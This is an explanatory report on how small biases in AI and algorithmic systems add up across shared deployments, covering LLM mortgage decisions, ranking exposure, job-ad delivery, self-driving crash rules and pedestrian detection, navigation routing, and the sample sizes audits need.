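Firms have begun using language-model agents to assist mortgage loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In its test of loan-processing tasks, the best commercial model had an F1 score of 80.8%, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The researchers also found systematic bias in how models judged whether people with non-English names were foreign. A method that adjusts the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

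Earlier tests had found racial gaps in the lending decisions themselves. Researchers at Lehigh University gave commercial models otherwise identical applications from Black and white borrowers. The models consistently recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates, according to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024).

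*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which five models set mortgage rates. With a short prompt, three of them charged Black applicants at least 13.1 basis points more, which matches or exceeds the raw gap in a study of actual US mortgages. On a $200,000 loan, 13.1 basis points come to $262 a year. When the prompt also gave details such as income, credit score and existing debts, four of the five models showed a larger gap than the study of actual mortgages found after similar adjustments.

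The prompts stated each applicant's race, which a lender would have little reason to do. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used names instead, in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications matched on risk. The decisions looked fair, but the models' internal workings still carried a racial bias. A lender that tested only the decisions would miss this bias, and a new prompt or further training might cause it to affect them.

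### Will a second score help?

The credit scores that mortgage lenders share are changing. In July 2025, FHFA announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would let lenders use VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to the classic FICO score, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA nearing deal to use new FICO credit scoring model for mortgages* (2025). They began accepting loans with the new score from approved lenders in April 2026. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) describes this as the first such change in decades.

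All their lenders have had access since September, and 37% of that month's conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). The FHA will accept both VantageScore 4.0 and the newer FICO 10T from January 2027. Both models track how a borrower's balances change over time.

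The choice of score can change what a borrower pays. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, told Once's publication that some borrowers have a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and that the difference can save them thousands of dollars in fees. A loan originator said that people with extensive credit histories, herself included, may score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on classic FICO. Neither account shows how the scores affect racial groups.

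A second score helps an applicant only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who passes either of two equally noisy scores. The borrower from B, whom a lender using one score refuses 54% of the time, would fail both scores 29% of the time if their errors were unrelated and 44% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation is plausible because both companies' models use credit bureau records, and a file with two accounts gives either model little information.

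More data could help where a second formula can't. FHFA's director, William Pulte, says the new models will help millions of reliable rent payers qualify for mortgages. When landlords report rent payments, tenants can build a credit record before applying for their first loan.

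## How does ranking turn small score differences into unequal attention?

Lenders use scores to approve or reject applicants, but job sites and freelance marketplaces often use them only to rank people. Users look mostly at the top of a list, a habit called position bias. The share of users' attention that a position receives is called its exposure.

In an experiment with social media posts, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that the top post drew a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its content. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for one-off shifts were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the 16th listing as a favourite than the first. Because the platform had not shuffled the order within its lists, some of that drop may have come from the lower listings being weaker rather than from their position.

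### Six applicants in one order

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a job site that ranks six software engineers. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. The site sorts by score, and attention falls with rank j according to a standard formula:

exposure = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

| Rank | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
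|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women score 0.03 lower on average, or about 4%, and get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

The size of the gap depends on the formula, which is a convention. If employers looked only at the first three names, the women would get no exposure. If employers read all six applications with equal care, which is plausible for such a short list, the order would hardly matter.

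A fixed sort also shows every employer the same order, and in this example no woman ever appears above a man. After 1,000 searches, men have averaged 710 looks each and women 391. If each employer instead scored the applicants separately, with random errors of about 0.05, the average woman would outscore the average man about a third of the time.

Singh and Joachims add in a footnote that the 0.03 difference might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women. The other 97% would still see the women at the bottom of the ranking, because a shared ranking built from everyone's preferences passes the bias of a few employers on to the rest. In the experiment on 108 large US companies, by contrast, applicants could partly avoid the most biased firms by applying elsewhere.

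People use a ranked list to find good results quickly, which is a persuasive reason for attention to follow relevance when the scores are accurate and far apart. If the three women had scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, giving both groups equal exposure would make roughly every second name on the list a poor match. The reason is less persuasive when the scores are nearly level. In a version of the example with scores from 0.81 to 0.76, equal exposure would make the list only about 0.4% less useful to employers, by Singh and Joachims's measure. If exposure were proportional to relevance, the women would get about 4% less of it instead of 45% less.

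### When attention feeds the next score

Exposure brings clicks, bookings and reviews, and many platforms use these to calculate the next score, which creates a feedback loop.

Suppose a booking site lists two equally good plumbers, one from group A with a score of 0.80 and one from group B with a score of 0.79. In each round, 1,000 customers open the page, and their attention falls with rank as in the table above. One in ten customers who look at a plumber books that plumber, and each booking adds 0.001 to the plumber's score. Before the second round, two new plumbers join, each with a score of 0.87.

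| | Plumber from A | Plumber from B |
|---|---|---|
| First round: score and place | 0.800, first | 0.790, second |
| First round: bookings | 100 | 63 |
| Second round: score and place | 0.900, first | 0.853, fourth |
| Second round: bookings | 100 | 43 |

If the site had listed B's plumber first in the opening round, the two plumbers would have swapped places in the second, with B's first on 0.89 and A's fourth on 0.863. A lead of 0.01 points in the opening round therefore decided which plumber got more than twice as many bookings as the other in the second.

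The site mistakenly counts bookings without counting looks. A's plumber got 100 bookings from 1,000 looks and B's got 63 from about 630, so both were booked about once every ten looks. Dividing bookings by looks would show that they were equally good, and this loop would stop. Singh and Joachims point out that methods exist for learning relevance correctly from clicks distorted by position.

Such corrections require estimating who looked at what, and they can't help a listing that nobody saw. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that users can give meaningful feedback only on items they have examined. A listing on the tenth page is likely to get little feedback, just as a refused borrower leaves no repayment record.

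### Do such loops occur on real platforms?

In the best-known experiment, Salganik and colleagues assigned listeners to separate "worlds", each with its own download counts and live rankings of songs. According to *The Ranking Effect*, popularity became more unequal where listeners saw the rankings, and a song's quality explained only part of its success. Early luck can favour anyone, but it leads to a gap between groups when a bias repeatedly gives members of the same group the better start.

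*Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) examined a home-services platform where customers rated workers. In nearly 70,000 ratings, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72, according to JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*. The lower ratings led non-white workers to earn 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned, so a rating gap of about 1.5% went with a pay gap of 9%.

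Rice Business reports that the platform later replaced the stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the racial gap disappeared for new workers. That is good evidence that the five-star scale itself contributed to the gap. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because ratings can also affect pay in other ways, such as when customers compare workers' stars directly.

Feedback can also narrow a gap. *No matter what the name, we're all the same*, a study of ride-sharing, summarises an Airbnb field experiment by Cui and colleagues in which hosts accepted African American guests less often. A review on the guest's page could reduce this discrimination, presumably because it gave hosts information beyond the guest's name. But a host has to accept a guest before the guest can earn a first review.

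Haulage companies with no ratings overcame this problem in the simulated freight market described earlier by picking up work that the favourite company had no room for. Ezaki and colleagues found that these companies' ratings approached their true quality within 30 days. Hauliers and plumbers can take only so many jobs, so some customers have to look further down the list, whereas any number of people can play the same song or video.

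### Fair parts, unfair whole

Groups can also receive unequal exposure even when nobody in the system treats them unfairly. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows how this happens when advertisers compete for one viewer.

They start from a definition of fairness between individuals. For each task, such as advertising a job, let D(u, v) measure how much two people u and v differ in ways that matter for that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p(u) is the chance that u gets the favourable outcome, a rule is fair when, for every pair of people,

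|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two people who are equally qualified for a job must therefore have the same chance of seeing the ad for it.

Suppose u and v are equally qualified, but u has just had a baby and is buying a lot for the home. An employer bids to show each of them a job ad half the time, which is fair. A seller of household goods bids for u 80% of the time and for v 20% of the time, which is also fair, because they differ as shoppers. The page has room for one ad, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both want the space. The chances of seeing the job ad are

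- for u: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%
- for v: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

The new parent is a quarter as likely to see the job, although both advertisers followed a fair rule. If most of the sought-after shoppers are women, women will see the job less often than men, even though an audit of either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of fair rules will produce unfair results when combined, whatever method the platform uses to choose between competing ads. The theorem doesn't imply that every pair will, but they believe the problem is common. They cite a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology jobs reached more men than women, even though the targeting was meant to be neutral.

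One solution is for the platform to pick an advertiser at random and then apply that advertiser's rule. If it tosses a coin between the two advertisers, u and v each see the job ad 25% of the time. But the ad space stays empty more often (35% of the time for u, up from 10%), and v sees over a third fewer job ads than before.

Requiring fairness on every task at once can leave all users worse off than an arrangement that breaks this rule, according to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020). *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) adds that an advertiser could get round the rule by posing as several advertisers. Both papers favour an alternative that lets users choose which categories of ad matter to them.

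Judgements that are fair individually can also produce unfair results when they are made in order. Dwork and Ilvento describe a company that interviews candidates one after another and stops when it accepts someone, so later candidates are never considered. For the six engineers, this process magnifies the gap far more than the attention formula does. If an employer works down the list, judges each applicant independently with the score as the probability of being found suitable, and hires the first suitable one, a man gets the job 99.1% of the time.

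### Who sees a job ad?

Facebook's owner, Meta, runs an auction each time it has space to show a user an ad. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The ad with the highest total value wins the auction, so a small difference in this prediction can decide who sees an ad. Suppose a job ad bids $10 and Meta predicts that 2.1% of men and 2.0% of women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the ad is worth 0.21 for a man and 0.20 for a woman. If the best competing ad is worth 0.205 for everyone, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. In practice, competing ads vary between auctions, so the split is less extreme.

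In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested the system by buying ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. At the extremes, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Among housing ads, the Black share of the audience reached ranged from 51% to 72%.

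Competition between advertisers partly explains such skews. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the ad with the lowest budget reached an audience more than 55% male, and the one with the highest budget reached an audience less than 45% male. That fits Dwork and Ilvento's account, in which some people's attention costs more because other advertisers want it. But the job ads had equal budgets and the same competitors, so the differences between their audiences must have come from how Facebook handled their content.

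Ali and colleagues tested whether users' own reactions explained the rest by making stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When shown to a general US audience, the "masculine" squares still reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with about 44% for the "feminine" ones. Facebook's software was evidently predicting who would be interested from the image file itself.

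Differences in who sees an ad may reflect differences in interests. Few people would object that an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. Differing interests are a weaker defense for job ads, but qualifications might also differ between groups. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared pairs of jobs that need the same skills. For example, delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, are 98% male, while more than half of those at Instacart, a grocery service, are female.

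The audience Facebook reached with the Domino's ad had a larger share of men than the audience it reached with the Instacart ad. Ads for software engineers and sales staff showed the same kind of skew in all three audiences tested for each job. The skew shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking applicants.

On LinkedIn, Imana and colleagues found no clear skew in eight of nine trials and borderline skew in the ninth, so skewed delivery doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of automated advertising. But the LinkedIn test was less sensitive, because the ads drew fewer than a thousand views each in the one audience with a published breakdown, and the researchers had to infer gender from location.

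Job recommendations can also differ only slightly by gender. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created pairs of profiles that differed only in gender on China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less than those recommended to men, and their wording was more stereotypically female by 0.07 standard deviations. Whether these small biases add up depends on how often people act on the recommendations and whether those choices influence later recommendations.

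The advertising skews, by contrast, were already large when researchers measured them. Outsiders can't see Meta's predicted action rates, so they can't tell whether the skews came from small differences in prediction, which the auction could amplify, or from large ones.

In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender. The Dutch body ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

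### A platform's attempt at correction

After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts bids to make the first group more like the second. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with this adjustment applied to one ad in each pair.

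Imbalance here is the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. Racial imbalance was above 10% in all 18 uncorrected ads and below 10% in all 18 corrected ones. The corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average across all 36 pairs, and each thousand people reached cost 12% more. In several cases, both groups saw less of the ad.

The system did much less for job and credit ads. Without correction, an ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black. When the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, the Black share fell to 43–44%, close to their estimate for the eligible audience, but it fell only to 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. Meta extended the system to those two categories voluntarily, so the settlement's targets don't apply to them.

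The settlement also counts how many times an ad is shown instead of how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

### Language models that choose from a list

A language model that chooses among applicants can have its own position bias, which *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from the human habit of looking at the top of a list. The model may favour certain places in the list it receives, or certain labels, such as "A" over "B". If a recruiter pastes in applicants in the order a job site ranked them, the model's bias could reinforce that order or work against it. Asking the model several times with the applicants shuffled reduces the effect of this bias.

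Shuffling the list can't remove a preference for what a listing contains. In the freight simulation, shuffling had no clear effect on how concentrated the agents' choices were on a few companies. The number of companies on each agent's list mattered more. For two of the three vendors' models, concentration rose steeply once the lists exceeded about ten companies, partly because longer lists overlap more, so more agents can pick the same favourite. Anthropic's model showed no such rise.

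*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring, an issue the pymetrics study left open. The researchers gave models a vacancy and several applicants, altered details to signal age, race and sex, and asked for the name of one person to interview. Because each answer names only one person, the top-ranked applicant gets all the exposure, and an applicant whom every model ranks a close second gets no interviews.

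## What happens when the same rules drive and route traffic?

Software in cars and navigation apps affects who risks being hit and whose street fills with traffic. Unlike job seekers, who can apply elsewhere if one employer turns them down, pedestrians can't choose which cars they encounter.

### A preference repeated across a fleet

Liu's argument starts from "crash optimisation", which means programming a car to take the least harmful course when it can't avoid a crash. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm would hit her, putting the risk on the person who took precautions.

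Suppose 30% of helmeted riders who are hit die, compared with 50% of unhelmeted ones. In 100 crashes, drivers who hit each kind of rider equally often would kill 15 helmeted riders and 25 unhelmeted ones. Cars that always hit the helmeted rider would kill 30 helmeted riders and no unhelmeted ones. Total deaths would fall by ten, but twice as many helmeted riders would die.

A single driver who swerved towards the person wearing a helmet could defend that choice, and the next driver might well swerve the other way. Liu argues that a fleet of self-driving cars removes this variety, because a manufacturer can send the same code to every car it sells. Cars that learn from experience may also arrive at the same behaviour without communicating, because they have similar goals and constraints. If the shared preference correlates with age or sex, the same groups bear the extra risk every time, although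 Liu doubts that the law would recognise this as discrimination.

The preference doesn't have to be strong, because a car that always picks the option with the lower expected harm will pick it whether the two figures are 0.50 and 0.10 or 0.50 and 0.49.

This is one of three types of structural discrimination that Liu describes. Another is that cars may favour their occupants, who are the manufacturer's customers, over everyone outside. Lin notes that a car designed to protect its occupants would do best to hit the lightest object it could, which puts children at more risk. The third is that cities may rebuild streets around self-driving cars and push pedestrians aside, as the jaywalking laws that the car industry encouraged in the 1920s did. Neither of these last two types depends on small decisions adding up, since a carmaker could favour its customers in a single car.

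Liu also imagines a deliberate version, in which some people carry an "immunity device" that steers cars away from them. In an unavoidable crash, the car would then hit someone else.

### How much would it matter?

Liu accepts that engineers expect unavoidable crashes to be rare and to become rarer. If the 100 crashes above were a whole country's total for a year, the shared rule would kill 15 more helmeted riders than human drivers would. If another 1,000 helmeted riders die each year in ordinary crashes, and self-driving cars prevent a tenth of those deaths, 85 fewer helmeted riders would die each year overall, even though the rule singles them out. This doesn't answer Liu's complaint about who bears the remaining risk, but it does limit the amount of harm involved.

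In an essay for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, John Danaher points out that the argument assumes human drivers' choices vary, but nobody has shown how much. If nearly all drivers already swerve away from children, a fleet programmed to do the same would change little. Manufacturers may also program their cars differently, though Danaher expects them to vary less than drivers do. Liu concedes in a footnote that drivers may hardly "decide" anything in the split second before a crash.

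A more basic objection is that cars don't rank people. In 2019, a UK workshop of researchers, companies and officials concluded that cars could not yet detect characteristics such as disability or ethnicity and act on them. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020), the participants thought it better for cars to predict where every object was heading and avoid it.

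A car can still accidentally penalise people for being careful. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested ordinary cars' braking systems under different street lighting and with different pedestrian clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. IIHS, a US road-safety institute, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that the clothing that makes people stand out to drivers may hide them from these systems. This closely resembles Lin's helmet example, except that nobody chose to put the careful person at risk.

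AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in night-time tests by AAA, a US motoring organisation, high-visibility clothing improved some cars' performance but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all. Overall, the systems have improved greatly, from avoiding none of the night-time collisions in AAA's 2019 tests to avoiding 60% in 2025.

### Whose morals would the fleet follow?

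If manufacturers did program crash preferences, they would need a source for them. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to build a single rule.

The method describes each possible outcome by a list of facts, x, such as how many people would be hit and how old they are. Each person's answers yield a list of weights, θ, one for each fact. The person's score for an outcome is the sum of each fact multiplied by its weight, θ · x, and the person prefers the outcome with the higher score. Averaging everyone's weights gives one set for the whole fleet.

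This looks like a fair compromise, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that it gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence. They imagined a population of two groups, each united in its moral views. The minority makes up a share α of the population. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the angle φ between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between them, at an angle ψ from the majority's arrow, where

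tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority gets its way in a share ψ ÷ φ of the disputed cases. The table applies this to a minority of 20%.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

The minority wins almost its full 20% share of the few disputes that arise when the groups nearly agree, but only 6% when they disagree about most things. In the second case, the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, so averaging them mostly shrinks the majority's weights and barely changes their direction. The rule averages the weights before any case comes up, then picks whichever outcome scores higher in each case, however narrow the margin.

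The result is worse if people answer strategically. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own so that the average equals the majority's true view. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two sides settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest.

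Picking one person at random and following that person's weights does give the minority its 20%. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, but it resembles traffic today, where the moral views that matter are those of whoever is driving. If a fifth of drivers held the minority view and acted on it, about a fifth of the disputed crashes would be settled their way. Replacing those drivers with an averaged rule would reduce that share, which is a precise version of Liu's worry about lost variety.

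The proof simplifies a great deal, since real groups disagree among themselves and moral dilemmas don't arise evenly in every direction. Its minority is a group with different moral views, not necessarily an ethnic or religious group. Disabled people may be both a social minority and a minority in their moral views. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that crash rules based on majority opinion could neglect minority groups' needs and rights.

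### Pedestrians the software misses

Unequal detection of pedestrians is a stronger candidate for a small bias that adds up than a rare moral dilemma, because a car must constantly detect people to avoid them. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs. The detectors came from published research, not from cars on sale. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find.

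| Groups compared | Average miss rates |
|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% and 23.8% |
| Women and men by day | 17.3% and 17.2% |
| Women and men at night | 36.6% and 33.2% |
| People with darker and lighter skin | 29.7% and 30.2% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, although the photographs included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. Children take up less of the image, and small figures are harder to detect, which probably explains much of the gap. Even the two detectors that missed the fewest people overlooked about 26% of children, compared with 5% of adults.

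The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than many headlines suggested. In August 2023, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* announced major gaps by age and race. The revised paper supports only the claim about age. Three of the eight detectors showed a statistically significant difference by skin tone, and all three missed people with lighter skin more often. By contrast, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light.

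Their own study looked at posture instead, using 194,909 images of pedestrians in European cities. Detectors did worse with people whose legs were together and with people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears to an oncoming car. Hiding a person's legs reduced detection more than hiding the head. The most accurate of the eight detectors also had the smallest gaps, so better software can sometimes help everyone while narrowing a gap.

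Those results give some reason to worry about wheelchair users, whose legs are often hidden or still, but they don't measure how often detectors miss them. There is little evidence on disability, partly because researchers have few pictures to test with. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one collection of more than 17,000 images of people with and without mobility aids, all taken indoors, and another of 5,819. Moura relies largely on anecdotes. In one, a researcher tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive through the junction, where it would have hit her.

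Missing a pedestrian in one photograph doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because a moving car takes many pictures and many self-driving cars also use radar or laser sensors. If a detector had three independent chances to spot each person, at the average rates in the table it would miss 1.3% of adults and 8.5% of children all three times. Both figures are much lower than the rates for a single picture, but the ratio between them has grown from less than 2 to more than 6. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a child who is small in one picture is still small a fraction of a second later.

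Evidence from cars on the road is scarce. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division, knew that its cars had trouble detecting children but kept the cars on the road, according to internal reports described in The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. In one test drive, the car hit a child-sized dummy at 28 miles per hour even though the software had recognised it, so better detection alone would not have prevented the collision.

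### Stopping for someone who wants to cross

In one US study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than White pedestrians because drivers were less likely to stop for them. Some researchers now want to use general-purpose language models to help cars decide when to stop for pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the US study, tests whether these models have similar biases.

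One study tested whether four language models would stop a car for a pedestrian, using descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which someone was about to cross. Some versions included details such as the person's sex, ethnicity or disability. Qwen-3, a small model, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as women and for 92% when the description gave no gender. It stopped for only 10% of people described as paralysed. Other models came much closer to equal treatment. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of people described as paralysed and for at least 99.6% of those in every other disability category. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, showed few significant differences, and some of those were only about half a percentage point.

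The label "paralysed" may itself have distorted the models' output, since it is an odd description of someone about to walk into the road. Cameras also don't attach such labels. But the model that wrote the first descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times unprompted, and Yoldas and colleagues had to remove those mentions by hand. The workshop's assurance that cars can't detect personal characteristics may therefore not hold for cars that use language models.

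In a separate test with photographs, one model's output was to stop the car for 7% of pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. That comparison is less reliable because the scenes differed in other ways. All these tests used still images or text, and none involved a car in traffic.

The same pedestrian encounters small differences in whether cars stop far more often than crash dilemmas. Someone who crosses in front of ten cars a day encounters 3,650 a year. With a gap of five percentage points, as with Llama-3.1, about 180 more of them would fail to stop. If each delays the pedestrian by five seconds, the total is about 15 minutes a year, which is a nuisance. It becomes dangerous if people tire of waiting and step out anyway.

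A shared rule also changes who waits. If every driver stops nine times in ten, regardless of who is waiting, the chance that three in a row drive past is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that every car runs the same software, which stops for nine people in ten and always misreads the tenth. Cars stop at the same overall rate, but all three cars, and any that follow, now drive past one person in ten. This is systemic rejection on the street, and it supports Liu's concern about shared code better than the example of the helmeted motorcyclist does, because it doesn't depend on a moral ranking or an unavoidable crash.

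### One best route

Navigation apps apply shared rules to far more journeys than self-driving cars do. Suppose two roads lead to the same place, and each takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. Drivers with varied tastes split 55 to 45 in favor of the first road. An app that gives every driver the same advice instead counts the first road as one minute better, perhaps because it has fewer turns, and sends cars there until congestion cancels that advantage.

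| Cars per hour | Varied drivers: first road, second road | Shared app: first road, second road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44, 36 | 80, 0 |
| 300 | 165, 135 | 200, 100 |
| 1,000 | 550, 450 | 550, 450 |
| 3,000 | 1,650, 1,350 | 1,550, 1,450 |

In light traffic, a mild preference sends every car down one road. In heavy traffic, congestion pushes the split back towards even, and with these numbers the app never adds more than 45 cars an hour to the first road. That correction requires up-to-date traffic information, because an app that reacted late could keep sending cars to a road that was already full.

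Apps can have a larger effect by revealing a road that few drivers knew about. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a main road that follows the same formula, so the trip takes 20 minutes. A residential street offers a route that takes 14 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. Once an app shows it to everyone, 300 cars an hour move there, and congestion evens out the travel times at 17 minutes. Every driver saves three minutes, but people on the residential street get the noise and fumes of a car every 12 seconds.

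Some towns have tried to keep this kind of traffic out. In 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of side streets to most nonresidents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

Who lives along the shortcuts determines whether through-traffic burdens one group more than another. *Beautiful… but at What Cost?* (Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) compared ordinary routes with routes chosen for qualities such as beauty, safety or simplicity. Scenic routes would take cars off highways and put many more of them around parks and, in some cases, in high-income areas. A routing preference can therefore burden wealthier residents. The effects varied from city to city, so a rule that spares poorer districts in one city may not do so in another.

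These calculations cover routes rather than actual traffic, and there is still little evidence that navigation apps harm any protected group. A stronger study would compare traffic on particular streets before and after an app changed its advice, and match the changes to who lives there. Even then, heavier traffic might bring customers to a street's shops as well as more noise for its residents.

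A neighbourhood can also lose out when cars avoid it. The UK workshop discussed a self-driving car that avoids an area with a high rate of vandalism, or doesn't pick up passengers there, where many of the residents belong to ethnic minorities. When one taxi driver avoids the area, another may still come, but a whole fleet following the same map could leave residents without a ride.

A shared map can fail disabled people even when it is designed for them. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) points out that accessibility maps and routing tools give each place a single label, although a missing kerb ramp can stop one wheelchair user and mean a short detour for another. The paper uses 8,883 judgements by 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters to test whether software can learn which obstacles each person can get past. A tool that relied on one average label would send some of them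 to kerbs they can't climb and others on detours they don't need.

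## How can anyone tell whether a deployed system has this effect?

A one-percentage-point gap between two groups' approval rates at a lender shows up only in records. An auditor needs many records to detect it, because chance alone makes any two groups' results differ a little.

### How many people it takes

Suppose an auditor wants to detect the invented lender's gap of 50% against 49%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, and wants an 80% chance of finding the gap if there is one. Statisticians call the second figure power. An online calculator from Select Statistics uses this formula for the number of people in each group:

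n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.960 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% power. For the lender, that gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2499) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 39,200

Hickey, Grant and colleagues explain in *Statistical primer* (2018) that the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap between two rates, so halving the gap quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a gap as large as 50% against 40% takes 389 people per group, according to *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

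The auditor needs a larger total sample when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the lender's applicants belong to B, the auditor needs about 22,000 people from B and 196,000 from A.

Few employers have nearly that many applicants for one job. The average position in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications. If its applicants reported their race at the same rates as everyone else, about 86 said they were Black and 342 said they were White. With those numbers, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 17 points. A gap of 12 points, which would lower the impact ratio to 0.8, would be statistically significant only about half the time. A lawsuit over one job at one employer faces the same limit.

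A vendor is in a much better position to detect this effect. Pymetrics held roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 600,000 from White applicants, enough to detect an overall gap of about 0.4 points.

A finding of "no significant difference" from a small organisation is weak evidence that there is no gap. If a lender with 1,000 applicants from each group measures a one-point gap, the margin of error is 4.4 points either way. The true gap could be more than five points, or group B could be three points ahead.

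An auditor who can run the software needs less data, because they can submit the same application twice under different names. In the tests of language models described earlier, the oldest model gave both candidates in a pair the same answer 94% of the time. At that rate of agreement, about 4,700 pairs are enough to detect a one-percentage-point gap. However, this test measures how the software responds to names, not the gap among real applicants.

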